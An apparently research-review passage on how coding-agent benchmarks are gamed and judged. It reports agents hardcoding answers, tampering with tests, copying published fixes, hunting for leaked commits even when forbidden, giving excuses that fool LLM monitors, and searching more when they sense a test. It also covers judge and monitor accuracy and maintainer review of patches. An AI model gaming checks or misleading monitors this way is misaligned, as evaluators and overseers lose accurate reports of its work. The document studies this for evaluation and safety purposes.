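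The file check mostly caught Gemini CLI deleting the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In one case, Gemini removed the script's time limit, and the researchers counted this as reward hacking even though the submitted program was correct.

The model judge, GPT-5, did best. The reviewers found 12 cases of reward hacking among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 missed two of them and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. People could also disagree about what counts as cheating on these problems. Agents hardcoded answers on 22% to 44% of the nine, but on no more than about 2% of the other problems.

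Twelve cases are too few for these error rates to distinguish one good judge from another. The reviewers only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed could count as an honest solution. The judge wasn't given the trajectory, so it couldn't have distinguished a copied program from an original one.

### Why longer runs are harder to judge

Nearly every run that passes an impossible task in *ImpossibleBench* has cheated, so researchers can test monitors on a larger set of runs without needing people to label them. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors to read 193 passing runs on the short exercises and 2,371 on the SWE-bench tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short exercises. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

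Some agents gave plausible excuses for what they did, which can mislead a monitor that reads their reasoning. One task was to make Django use the current names of two database settings instead of the outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility. Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, and overlooked that the code gave priority to the wrong one.

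*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on a wider range of hacks. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding assistant, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks range from editing tests to raising a time limit instead of speeding up slow code.

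The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but it is actually a macro F1 score. For each of the two classes, hacked and clean, F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right) with recall (*R*, the share of the class that the judge finds):

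F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The macro score is the average of the F1 values for the hacked and clean classes. A judge that called every conversation in TRACE clean would have F1 values of 0 and 0.65, and score about 33%. GPT-5.2's 45% is not far above that. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged conversations one at a time, but it missed a large share of the hacks.

Judges often cleared a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the assistant had been open about it. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering, which isn't always a mistake, since researchers disagree about whether careless work counts as reward hacking. When judges noticed a hack, they usually identified its type if it involved tests, but seldom if it involved leaked information or misuse of tools. This is a serious weakness for bug-fix benchmarks, where copying is the most common shortcut.

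Comparing runs helped every judge, and an evaluator who runs an agent several times on each task already has runs to compare. Adding judges may help less. The three best models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time, so a majority vote would repeat many of their mistakes. The scores may not carry over to real trajectories, because Deshpande and colleagues instructed Opus 4.5 to make the hacks subtle.

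### Attempts with the network on and off

Ludwig and colleagues audited complete trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, with three runs per task. The same three models judged each trajectory by majority vote. The containers held no later commits. The table gives the Multilingual results as percentages of all runs. The "original" prompt asks for an independent solution and forbids outside sources.

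| Model | Prompt | Network | Attempted a shortcut | Shortcut succeeded | Passed with its help | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | standard | on | 60.7 | 43.8 | 35.7 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek | standard | off | 58.7 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek | original | on | 14.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek | original | off | 13.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM | standard | on | 84.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
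| GLM | standard | off | 83.3 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 75.1 |
| GLM | original | on | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 75.3 |
| GLM | original | off | 9.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen | standard | on | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen | standard | off | 91.0 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen | original | on | 13.8 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen | original | off | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 79.0 |

Turning off the network hardly changed how often agents attempted a shortcut. Without it, Qwen still tried to obtain the original project's code in 66% of runs but never succeeded. Searches of the local history never succeeded either. Nearly all the remaining successes were cases where the judges thought the model had written code from memory.

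The original prompt, which warns that the evaluators will discard the solution if the agent seeks outside help, reduced attempts to between 9% and 14%. With this prompt and the network on, each model had nearly the same pass rate as with the standard prompt and the network off (75.3% and 75.1% for GLM). Since forbidding the lookups and blocking them had the same effect, web lookups probably added about 12 points to GLM's and Qwen's open-network scores.

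Those 12 points are much less than the 64% to 72% of runs that the two models passed with the help of a shortcut. The models could apparently have solved about four in five of those tasks without the shortcut, according to the formula for copied fixes. The estimate for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro is similar, at three in four.

The three models also attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs on DeepSWE under the standard prompt. But DeepSWE's tasks are new and have no published fix, so shortcuts helped agents pass in at most 7.7% of runs. The original prompt cut attempts to between 1% and 10% of runs, while pass rates rose or fell by at most six points. The scores alone would give an evaluator no reason to suspect that most runs under the standard prompt contained an attempt.

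### What 87.8% agreement hides

Two of the researchers labelled 400 of Qwen's trajectories, 100 from each combination of prompt and network access. They agreed with the panel on 87.8% of the attempts and 82.3% of the successes. Agreement on attempts rose to 95% with the standard prompt and the network on, but agreement was easiest to reach there because nearly every run contained a shortcut.

The panel did much worse under the original prompt with the network on. The researchers found a successful shortcut in 33 of the 100 runs, and the panel found only 10 of those. The prompt therefore reduced successful shortcuts from 88% of the sample to 33% by the human labels, and from 91% to 10% by the panel's, which makes the prompt look considerably more effective. The sample favours tasks whose labels differed between settings, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

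Each run had only one human reader, so the study doesn't establish how often two people would agree. Using the tested models as judges adds another uncertainty, because a model that treats a certain lookup as ordinary work when solving a task may do the same when judging one.

### Recall that leaves no trace

Code recalled from memory probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Under the original prompt, almost every shortcut the panel detected was recalled code. With the standard prompt and no network, recalling code was again nearly the only shortcut that could work, and the researchers and the panel agreed on 70% of the successes. They would have agreed on about 60% if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions.

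In DeepSWE, with the network off, the panel decided that DeepSeek had successfully used its memory in 24% of runs, which also raises doubts because the tasks had no published fix to remember. The model may have recalled related code from the same projects, which could help with a new feature. The panel may also have mistaken general knowledge of a library for recall.

The original prompt forbids recall, but it can't erase what the model has memorized. With the network off, the panel's count of successful shortcuts fell by 19 to 25 points when agents received this prompt, but pass rates stayed within about two points. Either the models hadn't needed recall to pass, or they kept using it without mentioning it. Judges can't tell which, because they read only what the model writes. Some developers also withhold a model's full reasoning from outside evaluators, which leaves even less to read.

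For the example bug, an audit is most useful for catching the copied fix and the tampered grade, because both require commands that the trajectory records. It can also catch a special-cased fix if the judge reads the code or sees the agent open the tests. It can show that an agent left out days deliberately only if the agent wrote this down.

### Shortcuts that accompany a pass

The Qwen team had also removed later commits from the training tasks in *The Verification Horizon* and turned off the network where a task didn't need it. The team's reviewer flagged fitting code to the visible tests most often, in 30% of runs. Those runs passed less often than average (52% compared with 60%). Retrieving a solution had the strongest positive correlation with passing, but it was only 0.05. Agents may look for solutions mainly when a task is hard, which would hide part of the benefit.

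The team then trained a model by reinforcement learning with a monitor that read each trajectory and lowered the reward if it found a known shortcut. Periodically, an AI reviewer searched recent runs for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table compares this model with one trained without the monitor, with results averaged over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
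|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Runs that passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks in total, but far more of its passes were free of known shortcuts. It may not have become a much better programmer, because a model that stops looking up fixes has to solve tasks whose fixes it would otherwise have copied, and those solutions now count as clean. The team also measured the result with the kind of monitor it had used in training, so the model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise.

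### Searching where nothing can leak

Gui chose 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and removed every source of the answer that he could. He deleted all later repository history and gave the agents no network access. The agents could only read files, so they submitted a proposed repair instead of editing the code. Nine models each attempted every task three times.

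Nearly all of them searched for the answer anyway, though some did so far more than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for it on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. On the same ten tasks, Kimi K2.7 made only the package queries on the build-script task, and Gui regards those queries as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui treats as a separate baseline, also made only those queries across all 20 tasks.

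In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was asked to repair a race condition in Linux, a bug that depends on the timing of two operations. The model looked for newer kernel code on the disk and then for later commits in the project's history. It widened the search by listing commits that no branch refers to, trying to reach the kernel's website and looking for cached source packages. When all of this failed, it wrote its own plan, which is all that a grader would have received.

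### Why Opus 4.8 copied in one study and not in another

Jain's auditor found that the same model, Opus 4.8, retrieved the fix in most of its SWE-Bench Pro runs at its highest effort setting. At a similar rate, Gui should have seen dozens of attempts in 60 runs, so chance can't explain the difference.

Most of the copying in Jain's study came from the web, which Gui had blocked. Blocking the network doesn't explain why an agent wouldn't attempt a lookup, since the models in Ludwig and colleagues' study kept trying without a connection, even though their lookups failed. Opus 4.8 may be less persistent than those models when it has no sign that an answer is available.

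The assignment may also matter. Gui asked for a plan, so the agent never saw a test fail after editing the code. Jain's agents had to produce a working patch, and pressure to continue and incomplete task descriptions may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. But the other eight models in Gui's study had the same assignment as Opus 4.8, and most searched repeatedly. The assignment can therefore explain the result only if Opus 4.8 is more sensitive to it than they are.

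No one has varied the network, the prompt and the assignment separately for Opus 4.8, so the cause is uncertain. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones, but Jain's result for the same model contradicts this. It is safer to conclude that Opus 4.8 rarely searches in a sealed, read-only setting.

### Whether models learned the habit in training

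Gui believes that models learned to search for leaked fixes during training, in environments that contained them. Several of his observations fit this explanation. The models searched even though searching never helped, and models from different developers used similar sequences of commands. Some of these commands, such as those that recover deleted commits, have few uses in ordinary programming. But he didn't train any models, so he can't show where the behaviour came from.

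The Qwen team's experiment provides some of the missing evidence. As training without the monitor continued, a growing share of the model's passes relied on shortcuts. With the penalty, such passes almost disappeared. Khursheed and colleagues similarly found that rewarding hacks made a small model hack more. Training can clearly increase hacking, but the Qwen team varied the penalty, not whether the environment was leaky or sealed. The team also used a Qwen model, and Gui's study includes none.

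Reasoning could also lead a model to search for the fix. In the run on the race condition, DeepSeek wrote that benchmark builders often copy a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be present. It could have learned this from public discussions of the SWE-bench leak, without ever being rewarded for using it. Programmers also routinely look for existing fixes, and models learn from what programmers write.

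One passage that Ludwig and colleagues added to the prompt stopped most attempts, which is evidence against a rigid habit but compatible with a learned default that instructions can override. To test Gui's claim directly, a developer could train two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and compare how often each searches in a sealed environment.

### Disputed labels and awareness of the test

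Gui's exception for package queries on the build-script task could apply to other searches too. In another FFmpeg task, the agent has to add missing header includes, the lines that tell a C program where functions are declared. MiniMax M3.1 Flash received a critical label on that task for a category that covers listing the installed headers, which a programmer might do to make this repair. The label alone doesn't establish cheating, though the exception might not clear the model, because the same run or a parallel one also searched the whole disk.

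The rule against `git log --all` also raises the attempt rates that Ludwig and colleagues report, though it can't account for most of them. With the standard prompt and the network on, Qwen tried to reach the original project's code in 68% of its runs on Multilingual, and that figure doesn't depend on what it did with the local history.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also search more for an existing fix. DeepSeek recognised "a benchmark setup" and searched more widely because of it, since a benchmark repository's history is likely to contain a later fix. In a company's current repository, no one has written the fix yet, so the same model might not search at all. Its attempt rate on a benchmark would then overstate its rate in ordinary work.

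### How to score a run with a detected hack

After detecting a hack, an evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this problem when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

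METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports three estimates from the same evaluation:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

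METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which underestimates what a model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which contribute most to an estimate this high. The confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

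Suppose an audit of the hundred invented runs on `parse_duration` flags the 14 copied fixes, the 2 special-cased fixes and the tampered grade. Counting these 17 runs as successes leaves the score at 80%, and counting them as failures lowers it to 63%. Discarding them gives 63 passes out of 83, or 76%, but this assumes that without cheating the agent would have passed the flagged runs as often as the others. That assumption fails if agents cheat mainly on the tasks they find hardest.

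The choice matters even more if an evaluator penalises failed attempts at a shortcut. With the standard prompt and no network, Qwen passed 76.9% of its runs on Multilingual. Subtracting the passes in which a shortcut helped leaves 50.6%. The panel found attempts in 91% of runs, so rejecting every run with an attempt would leave at most 9% and discard many patches that were produced without help from a shortcut.

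For a leaderboard, counting successful shortcuts as failures seems the best rule, because it gives developers no reason to tolerate them. Failed attempts at shortcuts are evidence about the model's conduct and should be reported separately. None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without the shortcut. Measuring that requires rerunning the task with the shortcut blocked.

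## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

A patch is of little use to a project until a maintainer merges it, and maintainers may reject one that passes the tests because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed agents' patches as they would new submissions. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for how often the same maintainers rejected human patches.

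### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents passed the tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on the whole benchmark, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from runs that the research organisation Epoch AI had already made with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 reference patches from their own projects.

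METR put each patch into a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They reviewed the patches in rounds, with no two patches for the same issue in one round. METR found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing the same issue several times. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason if they rejected it, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

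The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. Projects normally run continuous integration (automatic tests and style checks) on every pull request. These checks weren't available for the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. Overlooking them favours the agents, since a maintainer would normally expect a new test with a bug fix.

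### The baseline and the size of the gap

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable. Many of the rejections were therefore probably over small matters on which maintainers differ.

METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides the maintainers' scores by it:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68.

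The maintainers accept 68% of the reference patches, so a model whose patches they accept on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. A model whose patches they accept as often as the reference patches would score 100%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). These gaps imply an average test score *T* of about 58 and an average unadjusted maintainer score *M* of about 23, because *T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2.

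| Average over five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Score by the maintainers | 23% | 33% |
| Gap in points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Share of passing patches accepted | 39% | 58% |

After the adjustment, maintainers would reject about 42% of the passing patches, which is closer to two-fifths than to half.

METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This shrinks the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. Many of the agent patches that maintainers rejected were therefore close to acceptable, as were many of the rejected reference patches.

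### Whether the baseline treats agents and humans alike

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of mergeable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a patch that they should have rejected. Let *q* be the share of an agent's passing patches that are really mergeable, and *h* the chance that a maintainer accepts one that isn't. The share they accept is then

0.68*q* + *h*(1 − *q*).

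If maintainers never accept a bad patch (*h* = 0), an acceptance rate of 39% implies that *q* is about 57%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, *q* falls to 50%. Assuming *h* = 0 therefore overstates *q* if reviewers sometimes miss serious faults, which seems likely when they can't run the project's tests.

The comparison also puts agents at a disadvantage because a reference patch is the version a project finally merged, often after reviewers asked for changes, while the agent's patch is a first attempt. A fairer baseline would be human contributors' first drafts. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong post about METR's data, would not be surprised if open-source projects accepted fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass. If METR's maintainers accepted half of the human drafts that pass the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate for agents' passing patches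 would rise from 58% to about 79%.

The maintainers may also have recognised some reference patches, since the code is in their projects. METR acknowledges this and adds that they could also have identified AI-written code by its style. Recognising a merged patch would tend to raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error estimates leave out this uncertainty. Even at the low end of that gap, maintainers accept fewer patches than pass the tests, so the existence of a gap is much better established than its size.

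### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. The first is a core functionality failure, meaning the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs. The second is that the patch resolves the issue but breaks other code. The third and mildest is poor code quality, such as code that is long-winded or doesn't follow the project's standards.

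The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Those patches were wrong but passed because the tests were weak. The studies that added tests to Verified suggested that 10% to 20% of passing patches were wrong, well below the adjusted rejection rate of 42%. Code quality probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may also come from reviewers misjudging what the code does, since they relied largely on reading it.

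The models had different weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. They accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7, though many fewer of Opus 4's patches failed the tests and many more had poor code quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

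METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons, using estimates of how long each task would take a person.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
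| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tasks, but the maintainers clearly preferred Sonnet's code. The individual time horizons are rough because most tasks in Verified take people similar amounts of time, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. METR considers only the large difference between the two columns reliable.

### Whether the gap is growing

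The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. If the difference is real, benchmark scores would increasingly overstate how useful agents are, which would matter for forecasts of AI progress.

The difference also depends on which models and projects METR includes. If the comparison is limited to models that led the field when they came out, GPT-5 is excluded and the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 for scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence weak, which is fair because the trend is based on five models.

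*Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and concludes from the same data that language models hadn't improved at programming for more than a year. The post compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the others, and measures the squared error in predicting the model left out. The average error was lowest for no change, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

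Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, the simplest model often predicts best, because a line fitted to four points shifts depending on which point is left out. A constant rate also fits better than a step, so by the same test there would have been no improvement since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's reasons for rejection also show progress that a merge rate misses. An agent that used to fail the tests and now produces a patch that only needs tidying has improved, even if the maintainer rejects both versions.

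Commenters on the post also objected that the models alternate between flagship and cheaper ones and that none is newer than Sonnet 4.5.

### The earlier study of harder tasks

Seven months before the maintainer study, METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two large projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. They came from an experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and METR wanted to know why agents that did well on benchmarks had not helped the developers more.

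Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then picked one run per task and reviewed 15 of those runs, including four that had passed. They considered none of the 15 ready to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
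| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or type annotations | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. Except for problems with core functionality, they were about as common in passing runs as in failing ones, though four runs are too few for a firm comparison. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer spent on the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough.

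The later study's results look more favourable to agents, but its standard was easier to meet. Its reference patches change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The earlier reviewers also required tests, and every passing patch was missing some of them, while METR told the later reviewers to ignore tests. The later reviewers compared each patch with the human version, knowing which was which, and the study had no baseline for how often they would have rejected human work.

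The zero is also weaker evidence than it appears. Even if maintainers would accept 39% of passing patches, as they did in the later study, a reviewer would reject four in a row about one time in seven. Readers of *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong copy of the study, pointed to the small sample and to the choice of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for ignoring what users wanted. METR's second study included four other models, which partly addressed these criticisms.

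### One attempt, old issues and older models

METR's agents had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR agrees that this makes the comparison unequal and doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy a maintainer. It expects that better prompts would remove many of the problems with code quality and project standards. Its narrower claim is that a test score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help. The unequal comparison limits what the result implies about ability, but it doesn't weaken the claim about scores, because benchmarks don't give agents a reviewer's comments either.

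The lack of continuous integration in METR's study could have exaggerated the gap. Normally, a project's style checker reports a formatting error within minutes, and the contributor usually fixes it before a maintainer looks at the patch. In the study, maintainers had to find such errors themselves and could reject the patch for them. The issues were also old, so a maintainer may have applied today's standards to code written for an earlier version. Comparing against the baseline should correct for some of this, because the reference patches are just as old.

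METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It justified this partly by the human screening of Verified, but OpenAI's audit has since found many tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. METR checked the assumption using the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a rate several times higher. If the tests wrongly failed more patches than METR estimated, the maintainers' scores would rise and the gap would narrow.

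The study covered three projects and had four reviewers, so individual taste can affect the results a great deal. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether agents do worse on pytest or that maintainer is stricter.

The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, but benchmarks that imitate review provide more recent evidence. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for a merge, and a patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. In June 2026, Claude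 Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100.

FrontierCode scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a copy of the leaderboard from early October 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in version 1.1. The revision changed the rules, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. According to the newsletter Latent Space (2026), scores on one of FrontierCode's sets rose sharply towards December 2025, just after the release of the newest model METR tested. METR's acceptance rates are therefore probably too low for current agents.

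FrontierCode can't supply the missing rates because no maintainer looks at the finished patch. A list of criteria written in advance can omit a fault a reviewer would notice, or include a rule she would waive for an otherwise good patch. Cognition, which created the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, but it agrees with METR that working code often falls short of a project's standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) also supports this. It turns requirements that maintainers raised in real reviews, such as compatibility, into a second set of tests. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed these.

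### Acceptance and honesty

A maintainer's rejection isn't evidence that the agent gamed the tests. One issue in METR's 2025 study required a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or accented letters. The agent, Claude, wrote a function that passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. METR still marked the patch down in four of its five categories, because Claude had written too few tests, left gaps in the documentation, made formatting errors and added redundant checks. Claude had solved the problem, so it would have had no reason to game the tests.

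In a similar case from FrontierCode, the task was to print every warning in a program through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed where the function prints, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new destination. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

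Latent Space says wrong patches that pass are "not quite" reward hacks, because the fault is in the benchmark. That is reasonable if the agent overlooked something by mistake, but a maintainer's decision can't show whether the omission was deliberate.

Acceptance is equally poor evidence of honesty. An agent that copies the published fix is submitting the reference patch, and METR's maintainers accepted 68% of reference patches but only 39% of the passing patches from agents. An agent that replaced its own repairs with copies would therefore get more of its work merged, and its adjusted score would rise towards 100%. Maintainer review rewards this shortcut even more than the tests do, since a clumsy repair that passes the tests scores the same as a copied one.

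In a 2025 study, METR gave its agent internet access and told it to look for helpful discussion and earlier pull requests, but not to look at any code from after the base commit. In several runs, the agent found the human developer's pull request on GitHub anyway. METR excluded those runs, then checked all the other runs on the same issues by hand and found a few more. If METR had kept them, the study might have reported some mergeable patches, all of which the human developer had written.

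The 2026 study doesn't describe a similar check. Copying probably had little effect on its results, since NIST found copying to be rare in Verified runs by models from the same period. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in most of its passing runs, so maintainers reviewing those passing patches would often be judging their colleagues' work.

FrontierCode now treats whether a patch is mergeable and whether the agent looked up the solution as separate questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives a score of zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, even if the patch is mergeable.

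### The example bug in front of a maintainer

A maintainer of the duration library would see the issue and the changed lines, but not the trajectory. The table gives her likely decision on each of the six patches.

| Patch | What the maintainer sees | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | a working parser | accepts, unless she dislikes the style |
| Incomplete fix | a pattern without the letter `d` | rejects if she notices |
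| Special-cased fix | a table of two inputs and their answers | rejects |
| Copied fix | the project's own repair | accepts as often as the reference patch |
| Remembered fix | the project's own repair | accepts as often as the reference patch |
| Tampered grade | an unchanged parser | rejects |

A maintainer would probably notice the special-cased fix. She would also reject the patch from an agent that tampered with its grade, wherever the tampering took place, because that patch contains no repair. The incomplete fix is the hardest of the three wrong patches to spot, because a reviewer who has heard that the patch passed its tests may not look for a missing letter.

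In the hundred invented runs, 80 patches passed and 67 of them were correct. Suppose the maintainer rejects all 13 wrong patches and, like METR's reviewers, accepts 68% of the correct ones. She would merge about 46 patches, and dividing by the 68% baseline would bring the score back to 67. About 12 of the merged patches would be copied or remembered fixes. The adjusted score would include all 17 runs that produced such fixes, although the agent repaired the parser independently in only 50 runs.

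## Acceptance of agents' pull requests in live projects

Coding agents now open pull requests in thousands of public projects, and GitHub records which requests the maintainers merge. These decisions change real software, whereas the maintainers in METR's staged review only said what they would have done. A bug in a live project also usually has no published fix yet, so an agent can't copy or remember one. But the people who use agents choose the tasks and decide which patches to submit, so merge rates also depend on those choices.

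### Merge rates by agent

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They searched GitHub for traces that five agents leave, such as branch names and bot accounts, and found 456,535 pull requests. OpenAI's Codex produced 90% of them. To compare agents with people, they took 7,122 of these pull requests from repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 6,628 human ones from the same repositories. Projects had merged 76.8% of the human pull requests and a smaller share of each agent's.

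By 2026 the dataset had grown to 932,791 pull requests, including a subset of 33,596 from repositories with over 100 stars (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates for the whole subset. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 7,156 pull requests in that subset that were closed, came from projects with certain open-source licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than the submitter.

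| Agent | Over 500 stars, open ones included | Over 100 stars, open ones included | Closed, with outside comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Codex leads in all three columns, but the rest of the order depends on what the researchers count. In the first column, pull requests that were still open count as not merged. Nearly 30% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. If only closed ones count, Copilot's rate rises to about 54% and Devin's to about 50%, which puts Copilot ahead of Devin.

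### Comparing agents with the same people and projects

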